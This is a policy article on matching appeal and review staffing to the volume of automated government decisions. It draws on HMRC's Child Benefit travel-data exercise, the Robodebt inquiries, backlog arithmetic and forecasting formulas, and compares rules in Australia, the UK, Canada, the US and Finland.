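# Planning review and appeal capacity before scaling automated public decisions

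## How contested automated decisions become work for people

Public agencies use computer systems to help decide who gets benefits or visas, who owes a debt and how much tax people must pay. An *automated decision* is one about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely on its own, using fixed rules or machine learning. An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces or stops something, or demands money. People can usually challenge such a decision, and someone then has to read the evidence in the file, perhaps phone the person, and write down reasons. Software can multiply the number of decisions within weeks, but an agency can add people to answer challenges only as fast as it can recruit and train them. Planning review and appeal capacity means keeping the number of these staff in proportion to the number of decisions.

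In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) count simple data matching as AI, though they accept that others prefer a narrower definition. They do so because, in their view, failures of crude and sophisticated systems look alike from the outside. Both harm many people at once, and those people struggle to find the cause or contest the result. How sophisticated the software is therefore hardly matters when counting the work that reaches reviewers.

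### One case, from data match to tribunal

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began a large exercise to find parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) covers that exercise almost week by week. HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a computer match picked out the claimants and staff then made each decision to suspend payments manually. The exercise is therefore a borderline case, but the audit report is an unusually full record of how computer matches create work for people.

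A hypothetical mother of two in Belfast flies to Spain for a week, returns through Dublin and drives home across the border. Real claimants who took this kind of route were falsely matched. HMRC sends claimants' details to the Home Office, whose travel data come mainly from passenger information that airlines supply. Home Office analysts return the names of people who appear to have been away for twelve weeks or more. The data include her flight out but not her drive home, so she is on the list. HMRC staff remove some obvious mistakes, such as claimants who have died, and in this rollout they removed 2,077 of 40,537 matches that way.

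HMRC then opens an enquiry, suspends the claimant's payments at once and writes to her. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children loses £44.95 a week. The letter for travellers to European Economic Area countries had 14 pages and 73 questions, and claimants had a month to reply. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary from the family doctor. The claimant therefore does the first long piece of work on the case without pay.

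The claimant will quite likely phone. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about 23,794 enquiries, close to one per enquiry, though some people surely rang several times and others never. It had to set up a dedicated team to answer them. Other staff read the evidence claimants send back and, if it satisfies them, restore and backdate the payments. This was the usual outcome. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July had turned out to be eligible. Among claimants in Northern Ireland, the figure was 744 out of 826.

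If the evidence is insufficient, or she never replies, HMRC ends her entitlement and may try to recover what it thinks it has overpaid. She can then ask for what British law calls a mandatory reconsideration. This is a form of *internal review*, in which the agency that made the decision reconsiders it at the person's request. If HMRC upholds its decision, she can go to a tribunal. This is an *external appeal*, which a tribunal or court outside the agency decides. *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026), from the claimant advice site Benefits and Work, puts the wait for a social security appeal at around eight months.

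HMRC pays for the letters, telephone lines and reconsiderations. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs the tribunal, so much of the cost of a hearing falls on a different department from the one whose decision led to it. The business case for the exercise, which also covered some smaller ones, compared £389 million of gross savings over five years with £28 million of cost. The weeks a parent spends without money cost HMRC nothing unless it compensates her, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

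In Australia, a person who disputes a decision by Centrelink, the government's benefits service, can ask an experienced staff member for an explanation or go directly to a formal review by an Authorised Review Officer. Both are free. Services Australia's *Explanations and formal reviews of a Centrelink decision* gives targets of 14 days for the explanation call and 49 days for the review, and warns of a long queue for reviews. A person who disagrees with the officer's decision can seek two levels of review at the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), and then go to the courts on questions of law only. According to the Guides to Social Policy Law's *Review of social security decisions & the appeals system*, a computer's decision legally counts as one made by the head of the department, and people can challenge it in the same way.

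Agencies differ in how they handle payments while a decision is contested. In Australia, a person who disputes a debt keeps repaying it unless they ask for a pause. HMRC at first stopped payments on day one, but since March 2026 it has suspended them only when a claimant fails to answer within a month. The mathematics educator do Nascimento, in *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, argues that when a system refers a consequential case to a person, adverse effects should by default wait until that person has looked at it. Some people would then keep receiving money they have no right to (claimants had no such right in 39% of the closed cases in HMRC's first rollout). But an agency can usually recover the money later, and a family that has missed a month's income has less room to wait. The default therefore seems right for most benefits, with exceptions where delay is dangerous.

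The vocabulary also varies between countries. In Australia, Services Australia's *First contact about a decision and the internal review process* instructs staff not to call the internal steps appeals. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *Overview of the Administrative Review (Appeals) Process* (2023) uses "appeal" for every stage, starting with the agency's own reconsideration. Using "review" for steps inside the agency and "appeal" for steps outside it avoids confusion, although Australians call what their tribunal does "merits review". Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, defines this as a full reconsideration of the facts, the law and any discretion.

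Two ratios describe how much of this work a programme creates. The *contest rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge through internal review or external appeal. The *overturn rate* is the share of decided challenges in which the reviewer or tribunal changes or sets aside the decision. HMRC had found some 9,600 claimants ineligible by March 2026. Marks mentions around 300 reconsiderations by the end of April, and the National Audit Office counted 507 enquiries that HMRC had reopened on request but not yet settled. The contest rate was roughly 5 to 8 per cent, depending on how much those counts overlap.

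### Help, checks and challenges

People do three kinds of work around automated decisions. Some help claimants before a decision by answering calls, explaining forms, or telling them which documents are acceptable. Some carry out a *human check*, in which a person examines a case before the decision takes effect. Others decide challenges afterwards.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe human checks ranging from a reviewer who simply keeps or changes the computer's answer to one who treats it as a single input to her own judgement. Do Nascimento describes a system in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa that sorts incoming documents by confidence. It routes the clear ones automatically, sends the middling ones to an officer for one-click approval, and leaves the rest to the ordinary manual process. Checks can therefore create a queue of their own, and the people waiting in it may hear nothing.

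Work that an agency skips at one stage tends to come back at another, usually as a greater burden. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before writing to anyone, and removed 12% of matches because the claimant was plainly still employed in Britain. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too hard for them, and moved it to the end of the process. When it brought back a simpler version in late October, it restored 5,327 payments, 22% of all the cases. Most of the payroll evidence would have been available in August. By the time HMRC checked it, those families had lost income, and many had filled in a long form or telephoned.

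HMRC's reading of evidence is hard to classify because it came before the final decision on entitlement but after the payments had stopped. The suspension harmed the mother in Belfast, and no thorough check preceded it. When an agency says a person examines every case, that examination may come too late to prevent the harm.

The imbalance between decisions and challenges is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 adverse decisions a week, people contest 5% of them, and each challenge takes three hours. That is 150 hours of work, or five people who each have 30 hours a week for casework. Now the agency runs the same program over more records and issues 10,000. The additional computing costs next to nothing. The challenges need 1,500 hours and 50 people. (A proper staffing calculation has to allow for more than this.)

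Actual increases have been about that large. HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week starting 8 September 2025 and 5,240, nearly twenty times as many, in the week starting 20 October. According to Carney's figures, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, up from the 20,000 a year that staff had raised before it.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

The *backlog* is the number of challenges that have arrived and still await a decision. *Review capacity* is the number that the available staff can properly decide in a given period. One line of bookkeeping connects them:

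backlog next week = backlog now + arrivals − cases decided

If 500 cases are waiting at the start of a week, 120 arrive and 100 are decided, the next week starts with 520. The same calculation works for any period. The Social Security Tribunal's *Caseload statistics from April 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026* (2026) show that 1,351 income security appeals were waiting in Canada at the start of the quarter, 1,069 were received and 489 were concluded, which left 1,931 waiting at the end. The tribunal's employment insurance backlog fell from 635 to 180 in the same quarter because members concluded 456 appeals and only one new appeal arrived.

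The rule works for enquiries as well as challenges. Here are five weeks of HMRC's exercise, from the National Audit Office's weekly counts, with closures worked out by subtraction:

| Week starting (2025) | Open before | New | Closed | Open after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 8,668 | 4,024 | 185 | 12,507 |
| 13 October | 12,507 | 4,599 | 256 | 16,850 |
| 20 October | 16,850 | 5,240 | 321 | 21,769 |
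| 27 October | 21,769 | 743 | 2,508 | 20,004 |
| 3 November | 20,004 | 0 | 4,989 | 15,015 |

Closures were low in early October partly because many claimants were still within their month to reply. The change at the end of the month happened because HMRC stopped opening enquiries, ran the payroll check, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors think the telephone route probably lowered the standard of evidence. The definition of review capacity needs the word "properly" because an agency can clear a queue faster by checking cases less carefully.

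If arrivals stay above capacity, the backlog grows without limit, however small the gap. If A is weekly arrivals, C is weekly capacity and B is the starting backlog, the backlog after n weeks is B + n × (A − C). With 101 arrivals a week and capacity for 100, the backlog grows by 52 cases a year, which an agency might not notice. With 120 arrivals a week, it grows by 1,040 cases a year, and each year adds more than ten weeks to the wait. In practice, people eventually drop their cases, or the agency hires more staff or settles claims in bulk.

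Recovery is slow for the same reason. For example, a team of reviewers might be able to decide 100 cases a week and normally receive 90. If a new system raises arrivals to 200 a week for half a year, 2,600 cases will be left waiting. When arrivals return to 90, the reviewers can clear only ten of those cases a week, so the backlog will take 260 weeks, or five years, to clear.

Little's law turns a backlog into a waiting time. It takes its name from John Little, who published a proof in 1961, and it holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order the cases go in:

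average wait = backlog ÷ throughput

Throughput is the number of cases decided per period. Dividing the backlog by weekly throughput gives the *weeks of work in hand*, which is also the average wait. If 600 cases are waiting and reviewers decide 50 a week, both are 12 weeks. Canada's backlog of 1,931 income security appeals, at 489 decided per quarter, is almost four quarters of work.

When a backlog is growing, the law no longer holds exactly, but dividing the backlog by monthly completions still gives a useful forecast of the wait for somebody who joins the queue today, provided that throughput holds steady and cases are handled in order. This forecast can differ a lot from the published waiting time. ART's caseload report for July (ART, 2026) lists 3,436 new migration cases, 2,862 finalised and 81,372 on hand. The cases on hand amount to over 28 months of work, while the median time to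 finalise was 59 weeks, or under 14 months. The median understates the wait a new applicant faces because it covers only finished cases, many of which joined a shorter queue or were quick to deal with.

Tribunals in Britain are in a similar position. Their total number of open cases rose 16% in a year to 860,000 at the end of March 2026, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026). *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026) put the open caseload at its highest since 2013. In social security, Benefits and Work reports that the tribunal received 45,000 appeals in the first quarter of 2026 and dealt with 28,000. An agency planning to issue many more adverse decisions therefore can't assume that the tribunal has room for the appeals, although these figures don't show that automation caused the growth.

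Another measure is *utilisation*, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming cases take up. The backlog grows without limit if utilisation is above 100%. Queues still form when it is somewhat lower, because cases arrive in bunches and some take far longer than others.

Several proposals aim to keep automated decisions and the challenges to them in balance. An agency can forecast how many contacts, reviews and appeals its decisions will produce, and employ enough reviewers with real authority to change those decisions. It can also raise volume in steps, with a *stage gate* before each one (a set of conditions it must meet before it issues more decisions). Finally, it can set a *backlog trigger*, a limit chosen in advance at which it slows or stops automated adverse decisions.

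## What inquiries recommended and what official guidance requires

Official documents contain parts of these proposals, mostly as advice to a single agency about a single scheme. General rules on automated decisions tend to give people a way to challenge a decision without specifying how many staff must handle the challenges. As far as their published terms show, none sets a staffing ratio or backlog limit.

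Much of the specific advice comes from Australia, where three inquiries examined Robodebt, officially the Online Compliance Intervention. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax office records, and recipients were asked to explain any difference. The scheme filled gaps in their answers with an average of the tax figure.

### Three inquiries into Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), made eight recommendations to the Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink. One was to keep its compliance helpline adequately resourced. Until January 2017 the department had left the helpline's number off its letters, so people rang Centrelink's general lines, where waits were long, or went to an office. The department had recruited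 some staff and moved others to support the system's launch, but Glenn thought it had put too few of them on the telephones.

Glenn's last recommendation was that the department should evaluate the scheme comprehensively and think harder about the risk of recovering more than people owed before expanding it. The expansion should then be incremental. Glenn did not define what the evaluation had to find before expansion could go ahead, or how big an increment could be. The scheme could keep running at its existing volume in the meantime.

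A "key lesson" in the body of Glenn's report is that agencies launching large digital programmes should fund adequate manual support during the transition, which might mean hiring more staff or choosing a timetable that is realistic for the staff they have. This is the closest any of the three inquiries came to the principle that the number of decisions should be in proportion to the staff available. But Glenn did not make it a numbered recommendation, and he was writing about help for people struggling with a new online system. Extending it to reviews and appeals is an inference, though a natural one.

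Several of Glenn's other recommendations would have made work for staff. He recommended that the department obtain income evidence from employers or banks when people had genuinely tried and failed to get it themselves, and that it consider telephoning vulnerable people who did not answer its letters. The department expected much of its savings to come from moving this kind of work to the public. Glenn did not estimate how many hours it would take the department to do some of it again.

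A Senate committee chaired by Rachel Siewert went further the same year. The first of the 21 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations* was to put the scheme on hold until the department had fixed every flaw in procedural fairness and carried out the other recommendations. The committee based this on unfairness and did not specify a queue size at which automation should stop.

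The committee was also the only one of the three inquiries to recommend planning for external appeals. It had heard that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced by the ART, faced a surge in work that nobody had adequately planned for. It recommended reviewing the tribunal's operating budgets so that these cases would progress within appropriate timeframes, and reviewing funding for community legal centres, which could not meet demand for advice. It also wanted more investment in the department's staff and communication channels so that people could get through sooner.

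Another of its recommendations shows why such lists need staffing estimates. It said specialist officers should immediately reassess every debt based on averaged income, using data from employers. According to Glenn, the department sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people in 2016. If half of those cases needed reassessment and each took three hours (both figures are guesses), the work would take about 120 people a year, each doing 30 hours of casework a week without leave. The same specialists would also have been the obvious choice to staff the helpline.

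The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Three of them bear most directly on automation and the people who have to deal with its results:

- **13.1** Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, should consult frontline staff genuinely when it designs and introduces new programmes.
- **17.1** The Commonwealth should consider legislating for a consistent framework for automation in government services. People affected should have a clear path to review, websites should explain the automation in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms.
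- **17.2** The Commonwealth should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. Its remit would include technical matters, fairness, bias and usability.

Under recommendation 13.1, the agency would consult frontline staff but would not have to ask them for a forecast, though they are well placed to predict who will telephone and why. A "clear path" to review could be very slow, and waiting times are not on the audit body's list of subjects. Recommendation 17.1 does not specify that a person must conduct the review. Under both 17.1 and 17.2, the government would only have to consider acting, so it could accept them without promising a law.

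Recommendations 15.5 and 15.6 are less prominent but may matter more for review and appeal capacity. Under them, agencies would document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from compliance measures, and give that material to the Department of Finance. The commission did not mention there how often people contest decisions, but the cost of answering challenges reduces the net saving, so a Finance official with those papers could reasonably ask how many challenges the agency expects.

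Under Recommendation 18.1, staff would not start or continue recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allowed them to. At present, the person has to ask for recovery to be paused. The change would not shorten any queue, but the agency would bear more of the burden of a long one.

More telephone staff and a faster tribunal would have helped people get wrong debts corrected sooner, but they could not have made Robodebt lawful. Glenn accepted the scheme's purpose and was satisfied that its debts were accurate on the information the department had. The Royal Commission later found the scheme unlawful, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* recounts.

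### What became of the recommendations

The scheme ran until 2019 and calculated debts for more than 400,000 people, according to Chaney (2026) in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, a policy paper by an independent member of the federal parliament.

Progress on the Royal Commission's proposals has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on automated decisions in January 2025. More than a year later, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) confirmed that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 and was still developing a legislative framework. It listed transparency, fairness and accountability, and consistency across government as the consultation's main themes, but not review capacity.

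The framework is meant to be technology-neutral, which would close a gap. Australia's policy on responsible use of AI in government has mandatory requirements, but Chaney points out that it doesn't cover automation by fixed rules, such as Robodebt. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making does cover automation of that kind, but it is voluntary.

In July 2026 six ministers put the framework, which was already being developed, on a list of AI safety priorities. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* has one sentence on the framework, which promises to develop it but doesn't mention reviewers or backlogs. In September a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

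Some interim rules exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that new provisions for automated decisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards, and refers them to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they substantially automate. This modest step is useful because outsiders can hardly ask whether an agency has enough reviewers if they don't know that it automates decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

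In November 2025 the government extended automation in care services by making an Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collected the data, but the tool set the level of funding and the assessors could not override it. iTnews reports that a Senate inquiry heard the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. The contest rate cannot be calculated without the total number of adverse decisions.

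The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, has moved further from the Royal Commission's "clear path". The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised a bill that would remove ordinary internal review by a more senior officer when a decision was automated. Instead, the head of the agency could intervene when they saw fit. UTS argues that Australian officials use similar override powers in visa cases only in highly exceptional circumstances. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reported in August that the bill had passed.

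If the final Act kept that provision, the review queue would stay short because most people would have lost the right to a review. The errors would remain, and some of the people affected would presumably go to the tribunal, the Ombudsman or their member of parliament instead. This would satisfy a rule that only limited the backlog of internal reviews, which is a good reason to pair any such limit with a right to review.

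### Chaney's private member's bill

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as legislating what the Royal Commission recommended. The bill would go further in some respects, requiring human oversight of high-risk decisions and a power to override them, neither of which is in the wording of recommendations 17.1 or 17.2. The public register of automated systems is also Chaney's own means of providing the transparency that the commission wanted from departmental websites.

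None of the published descriptions of the bill mentions a duty to fund or staff reviews. Chaney promises a "fast, genuine right to review" without explaining who would provide the reviewers. The machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on an independent parliamentary tracking site, lists risk assessments, notices, explanations, human override, preserved avenues for review, and auditing by the Ombudsman. Summaries can leave out clauses, so the bill may still contain such a duty, but the omission suggests that review capacity was not one of its selling points.

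Chaney discusses the problem more frankly in the policy paper behind the bill. She wants a rapid internal review and an external appeal for high-risk decisions. She considers the current wait of up to 90 days for an NDIS review too long when a decision could endanger someone's life. She concedes that agencies might face "a flood of reviews", and suggests that some low-risk uses may not need review rights. One of her constituents likewise suggested qualifying appeals in some way so that they would not clog the system. Chaney asks for adequate resources only for the independent overseer, such as the Ombudsman.

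Dropping review rights for low-risk decisions would probably reduce the review workload only slightly. People mostly contest decisions that leave them worse off, and Chaney would keep and strengthen the right to review for those decisions. Her proposal could therefore increase the number of challenges that take longest to resolve, because she also wants external reviewers to remake the decision by hand instead of running the tool again. The proposal is good for claimants, but it needs a staffing estimate.

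The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. The government is unlikely to support it while preparing its own framework.

### Rules in other countries

British law used to prohibit wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make them more freely if they apply safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, organisations must tell people about the automated process, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention, and allow them to contest the decision. The last three take up staff time, but the safeguards don't specify how many staff an organisation needs or how long people can be made to wait.

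An organisation can avoid this regime by involving a person before the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, sets a fairly demanding test for that person in draft guidance that it opened for consultation in March. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the person needs real authority, an understanding of the basis for the computer's output, and the ability to override it. The staff who suspended Child Benefit for HMRC would pass this test only if they were able to reject a match. Either way, British agencies have to find staff time for human checks before the decision or interventions after it.

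Regulations require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) expected the code later that year. The Secretary of State can also vary or expand the safeguards by regulation, so a minister might be able to add a rule on review capacity without a new Act.

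Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, bases safeguards on a system's impact. A department must assess the system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also tell people how they can challenge the result. As a side effect, the upper-level rule limits the volume of decisions, because a department can issue no more than its staff can make. This limit doesn't apply at the lower levels, where computers can decide alone.

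The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact and monitor them. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using any system that does not meet these minimum practices unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

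The memorandum does not set a number of days after which human review is no longer timely. One could plausibly infer that a year-long backlog makes review untimely and so obliges the agency to stop, but an agency with a long queue would have a strong incentive to interpret the memorandum differently.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation in 2023 on timeliness in agency adjudication. It encourages agencies to collect data on their caseloads, set goals for timeliness, and look at staffing and procedure when cases pile up. It applies whether or not a computer made the original decision. These steps are close to ordinary capacity planning, but they are advisory and directed at those who decide the cases, who often have no control over how many adverse decisions reach them.

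Finland has perhaps the firmest guarantee of a human reviewer. Under rules in force since May 2023, an authority can automate only cases that it has judged in advance not to need individual consideration. A person must generally be able to request reconsideration from the authority free of charge, and the authority cannot automate the reconsideration. An official must therefore handle each request, but the rules set no minimum number of officials.

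### The documents compared

The table covers both recommendations and binding rules. A dash means that the recommendations or principal rules have no specific provision on the point. For Chaney's bill, a dash means only that the published descriptions mention no such provision.

| Document | Forecast | Staffing | Staged volume | Pause | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn (advice) | – | Resource the helpline | Evaluate first, then expand incrementally | – | More staff assistance, but no new right |
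| Senate committee, in Parliament of Australia (advice) | Plan the tribunal's budget for more appeals | More staff to answer calls | – | Put the scheme on hold until it is fair | Specialists to reassess averaged debts |
| Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (advice) | Document budget assumptions | More social workers | – | Stop recovery of disputed debts | Clear path to review |
| Chaney's bill, as described by OPAX (proposal) | – | – | – | – | Override for high-risk uses, existing review routes kept |
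| UK data protection law (binding) | – | – | – | – | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Canada's directive (binding on departments) | – | – | – | – | Person makes the final decision at the upper two levels |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (binding on agencies) | – | – | – | Stop non-compliant systems | Timely human review where appropriate |
| US Administrative Conference (advice) | Collect caseload data | Consider staffing needs | – | – | – |
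| Finland's 2023 rules (binding) | – | – | – | – | Free reconsideration by a person |

The right to human review is the only feature that most of the binding rules share. Increasing volume in stages appears only in Glenn's advice about a single scheme. The pauses respond to unfairness, a disputed debt or non-compliance, but not to a growing queue. None of these documents requires a staffing ratio or a numerical backlog trigger, though what went wrong in earlier schemes may still justify one. Much of this pattern may be explained by budgets, since a right to review costs a legislature almost nothing to grant, while a staffing duty commits future spending.

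Review deadlines come closest to setting a numerical limit on the backlog. Services Australia has a 49-day target for formal reviews, so once the queue holds more than seven weeks of work, people who join it will probably wait longer than the target. But the target applies to the reviewers, and if they miss it, no one is required to slow the automated decisions that create their work.

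## Forecasting contacts, reviews and appeals

An agency can estimate how many people will phone, ask for a review or appeal before it sends a single letter. The estimate takes three lines of multiplication:

internal reviews = decisions × share adverse × contest rate

external appeals = internal reviews × share upheld × share taken further

calls and visits = letters sent × contact rate

The *share upheld* is the proportion of reviews in which the reviewer leaves the decision unchanged. The *share taken further* is the proportion of these unchanged decisions that people then take to a tribunal. The *contact rate* is the average number of calls and visits that follow each letter. If people can skip the internal review and go straight to a tribunal, the forecast needs a separate line for those appeals.

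Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, sends one letter per decision and gets 0.4 calls per letter. Its staff answer 40,000 calls. If 30% of the decisions are adverse and people contest 5% of those, reviewers receive 1,500 cases. If reviewers uphold the original decision in 70% of these cases and 40% of the people affected appeal, the tribunal receives 420 appeals. Small errors compound, so if each of the five numbers behind the 420 appeals turns out to be 20% higher than expected, the tribunal receives about 1,045.

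Economists use nearly the same formula to explain past appeals. In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026) express the number of appeals as requests for a service multiplied by the refusal rate and the propensity to appeal after a refusal. Their data on the personal independence payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, allow a rough test of the longer version. The Department for Work and Pensions received 929,811 applications in 2025-26. Claimants asked for a mandatory reconsideration of 32.4% of initial decisions, the department refused 74.4% of those requests, and 43.7% of the people it refused went on to appeal. Multiplying these figures gives about 98,000 appeals, compared with the 86,820 the tribunal received.

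The estimate is 13% too high, partly because the first rate is a share of completed decisions and some applicants withdraw before they get one. A real forecast would probably be less accurate, since it would have to use last year's rates.

The PIP figures also show that "adverse" needs a wide definition. Some claimants ask for a reconsideration because they think their award should be higher. Parents of children with special educational needs often appeal against the contents of a support plan that the council has granted. An agency that counts only outright refusals as adverse will underestimate the number of challenges.

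### Delays and surges

Challenges arrive weeks or months after the decisions that cause them. People need time to understand the letter, find old payslips and perhaps get advice. Under Robodebt they at first had 21 days to answer the opening letter, and the debt notice came only after a reminder, as Glenn describes. A forecast by week therefore has to spread the challenges out:

reviews this week = the sum, over all earlier weeks, of adverse decisions in that week × contest rate × share of challengers who wait that long

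For example, suppose an agency starts issuing 1,000 adverse decisions a week, and people eventually contest 5% of them. Nobody asks for a review in the first four weeks after a decision, and the requests then arrive evenly over the following eight. By the end of the programme's eighth week, the agency has issued 8,000 decisions and received about 38 of the 400 requests they will eventually produce. A manager who divides the requests received by the decisions issued gets a contest rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure, and may conclude that it is safe to expand.

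Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting challenges by the date of the original decision and waiting until the deadline for challenging has passed before calculating a rate. Public statistics rarely allow this. Rizzotti and Tomlinson warn that their rates compare events in the same year, although an appeal may concern a decision from the year before.

A sudden increase in decisions produces a sudden increase in appeals, even if people are no more likely to appeal than before. *Why Has There Been a 264% Increase in Asylum Appeals?* (Tomlinson, 2024) attributes one such increase to the Home Office deciding asylum claims much faster. Appeals rose from 8,019 in 2022-23 to 29,172 in 2023-24, and each of the last two quarters brought more appeals than the whole previous year. The tribunal completed 9,943 appeals, so the number pending rose from 7,510 to 27,133. Officials who knew the planned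 number of decisions and the usual rates of refusal and appeal could have predicted most of this.

Software errors are harder to forecast than caseworkers' errors because a single fault can affect many people at once. Caseworkers make different mistakes on different days, and these tend to average out. If 10,000 people each have an independent 5% chance of contesting a decision, the agency can expect about 500 challenges, and the actual number will usually be within 45 of that. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the program has a fault affecting thousands of cases, which would raise the contest rate to 30% and the number of challenges to about 3,000. The weighted average of the two outcomes, 750, is a bad forecast because the agency will get either about 500 challenges or about 3,000. It would do better to staff for 500 and decide in advance how it would handle 3,000.

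A shared error also makes challenges arrive close together, because the agency sends the letters around the same time and their deadlines cluster. The families whose drive home from Dublin was missing from HMRC's travel data all had the same reason to object. Once an advice charity or a newspaper works out the error, everyone else affected can use the explanation, which raises the contest rate while the letters are still going out.

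### What Robodebt's pilot implied

The Australian government had most of the numbers needed for a forecast before it launched Robodebt. In 2015 the Department of Human Services tried the approach on samples of 1,000 and 1,600 people. Glenn reports that 40% of people made contact after the first letter and 10% made contact about the outcome, whether or not they had been in touch before. The department found a debt in 69.6% of cases. People lodged 45 appeals, the department's term for requests for internal review. That is 1.7% of the 2,600 people sampled, which the department reported as 2%, below its normal rate.

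For 2016-17 the department planned about 783,000 of these interventions. Applying the pilot's rates gives the following:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People making contact after the first letter | 783,000 × 40% | 313,200 |
| People making contact about the outcome | 783,000 × 10% | 78,300 |
| Debts | 783,000 × 69.6% | about 545,000 |
| Internal reviews, at the reported rate | 783,000 × 2% | about 15,700 |
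| Internal reviews, at four times that rate | 783,000 × 8% | about 62,600 |

The 2% pilot figure is a share of everyone the department wrote to. Only about 1,810 of them ended up with a debt, so the figure is about 2.5% as a share of adverse decisions. A forecaster can multiply the 2% by the number of people contacted or the 2.5% by the number of adverse decisions. At 8%, the top of the range for HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, Robodebt's 545,000 expected debts would lead to about 43,600 reviews.

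Quadrupling the pilot's rate is a guess, but worth testing, because staff worked out many of the pilot debts while talking to the person on the phone, whereas the full scheme directed people to a website. The pilot's count was also taken early. When the department wrote its report, nine people had withdrawn their appeals after a further explanation, and reviewers had finalised only eight appeals, changing the decision in seven. Eight cases are far too few to estimate an overturn rate, but the seven changes might have been a reason to wait for the remaining results.

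Forecasting appeals to the tribunal requires rates that the pilot could not provide. If about a third of reconsiderations led to an appeal, as in the British PIP figures, there would be about 5,100 external appeals at the 2% rate and 20,400 at 8%. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because disability claims differ from disputed debts.

The pilot implied that about 20 people made contact for every one who asked for a review. Assuming 20 minutes per contact and three hours per review, contacts would take more than twice as much staff time as reviews. The 40% is also a share of people, many of whom call again, so it understates the number of contacts. One woman in Glenn's report had at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months, and a man with a A$92 debt spent over an hour and a half on three calls. HMRC received nearly one call per enquiry, and at that rate 783,000 interventions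 would generate about 740,000 calls.

Calls and visits, more than formal reviews, overwhelmed Centrelink. Glenn concluded that the department had underestimated how hard people would find the online system and how much they would need its call centres and offices. His office had warned in 2015 that moving services online often leads to more contacts. The department's risk plan included a shortage of resources, but not the possibility that people who couldn't use the website would cause one.

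A forecast of calls and formal reviews would have missed two other kinds of work. People could ask for a reassessment every time they had new information. Glenn thought reassessments settled many problems that the department never recorded as complaints. Other people went to Glenn's office, which received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 in July 2016.

### What moves the contest rate

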